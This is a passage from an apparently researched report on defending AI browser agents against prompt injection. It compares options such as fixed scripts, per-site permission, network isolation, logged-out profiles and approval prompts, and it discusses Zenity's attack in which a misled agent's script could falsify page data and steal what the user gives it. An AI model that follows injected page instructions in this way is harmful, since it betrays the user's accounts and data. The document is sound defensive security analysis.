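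| Fixed, reviewed scripts | Code that the developer has not examined | Misuse the available functions or put false data in the page | Jobs the developer did not foresee |
| Permission for each site | Scripts on sites the user has not approved | Do anything a script can do on an approved site | Time spent on prompts, and scripts on refused sites |
| No network access | Requests to the site's server or the attacker's | Influence the result that returns to the model | Loading more rows or further pages |
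| Logged-out profile | Use of the accounts in the user's everyday browser | Falsify answers and steal what the user gives the agent | Every task that needs a login |

Removing the script tool is the simplest option and would have stopped the worst part of Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome. It is uncertain how much less the agent could do for users without it. *Building Browser Agents* reports that an agent designed to interact with pages as people do completed about 85% of 53 challenges in the WebGames benchmark, compared with 95.7% for people. That suggests an agent can do a great deal without running arbitrary code, but the paper does not compare the same agent with and without a script tool. Its author, Aram Vardanyan, runs a company that makes a browser agent.

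An isolated world mainly protects the code from the page. It would not have stopped the Zenity attack, in which the attacker influenced Claude's script itself and Gmail did not interfere with it. Developers should still use an isolated world where they can, because it makes the returned value somewhat harder to falsify, but they should not count it as a defence against a misled model.

Fixed scripts keep much of the benefit of code. For example, a developer could write a function that returns every row of a table, and the model would supply only the table's number. A reviewer could understand the call, as with a site-defined tool, and the agent's developer would control what the function does. *Building Browser Agents* similarly recommends building specialised tools and enforcing safety limits in ordinary software instead of relying on a model's judgement. If the user needs an unusual calculation,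 the agent could run it afterwards in a separate environment that has the data but no web page or login.

The review would also have to cover the functions' arguments, because a function that accepts any address to contact, or any code to apply to each row, would bring back most of the original problem. Results from reviewed functions would still be untrusted.

Per-site permission would let a user allow scripts on a public statistics site and refuse them in webmail, but it would not limit what an attack could do on an allowed site. A user may also approve a script tool to extract data without realising that it can make changes. In Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa*, Nunzio Fiore, whose company makes AI agents for businesses, describes the general danger as a tool authorised to read that has learned to write. A sensible permission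 would separate reading from running code and list every origin whose frames the code could reach.

Blocking only the usual function for making requests would not be enough to cut off a script's network access. The script can still make the page send a request by clicking a button or adding an image, and it can leave behind code that runs later. Blocking all of the page's requests is also difficult, because the script shares the page with the site's own code, which needs the network.

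A safer version would copy the page's contents into an environment with no network access, session or connection to the original page, and run the script on the copy. The script could sort or count what was already there, but the agent would have to click to load older messages or the next page of results. The model would still receive the script's result and might pass it on through another tool, so this restriction works best together with limits on where the agent can send data.

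A logged-out profile removes the most valuable target, the user's logged-in accounts. It suits research on public websites, where an agent may need flexible code but doesn't need the user's email. If the user signs in to an account to finish a task, the protection is lost, because any script on that site can use the session. Email and banking tasks require a login, so the stronger choices there are fixed scripts or no script tool.

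### Approval prompts and fatigue

Chrome, SOPGuard and ceLLMate all leave some decisions to the user, which is reasonable when software cannot distinguish a legitimate transfer from a theft. A user may want the agent to send a delivery address from a shop to a friend, and Wang and colleagues chose to ask the user about such transfers because blocking them all would make the agent less useful.

SOPGuard could show users too many warnings. It checks every action that crosses between origins, and the SOPGuard paper does not describe a way to remember an earlier approval. If an agent copies 12 ingredients from a recipe into separate searches on a grocer's site, the user could see 12 warnings about a task they had asked for. If a real attack then triggered another warning, the user might approve it from habit.

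Research on these defences offers little direct evidence that frequent prompts lead people to approve attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that too many false alarms would frustrate people. They showed that labelling data with every site in the history would often be wrong, but did not measure how users responded. Meng and colleagues tested whether models chose the right policies, but not whether people noticed the wrong ones in the confirmation box. Neither study shows how many prompts it takes before people stop reading them, or how many attacks they would then approve.

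Product decisions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Google has said it wants to reduce unnecessary friction, and Anthropic has made automatic approval the default in Claude in Chrome's newer panel. These choices show that the companies expect users to dislike frequent interruptions, but not that users who see fewer prompts make better decisions.

Approval prompts can also fail because the user lacks information, which is a separate problem from fatigue. In Zenity's test, the plan did not show what the script would do, so even an attentive person could have approved it, and fewer prompts would not have helped.

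ceLLMate's approach of asking once, before the agent reads anything hostile, should reduce fatigue. It also gives the user something specific to check, such as a spending limit. The disadvantage is that the user has to anticipate what the task will need. SOPGuard asks later, when it can name the two sites involved, but it may ask often. Combining them could work well: the user would approve an expected transfer from the recipe site to the grocer at the start, and the browser would interrupt only if the agent tried to send something elsewhere. Researchers would need to test this with people who have been using an agent for weeks, since someone seeing their first warning is likely to read it.
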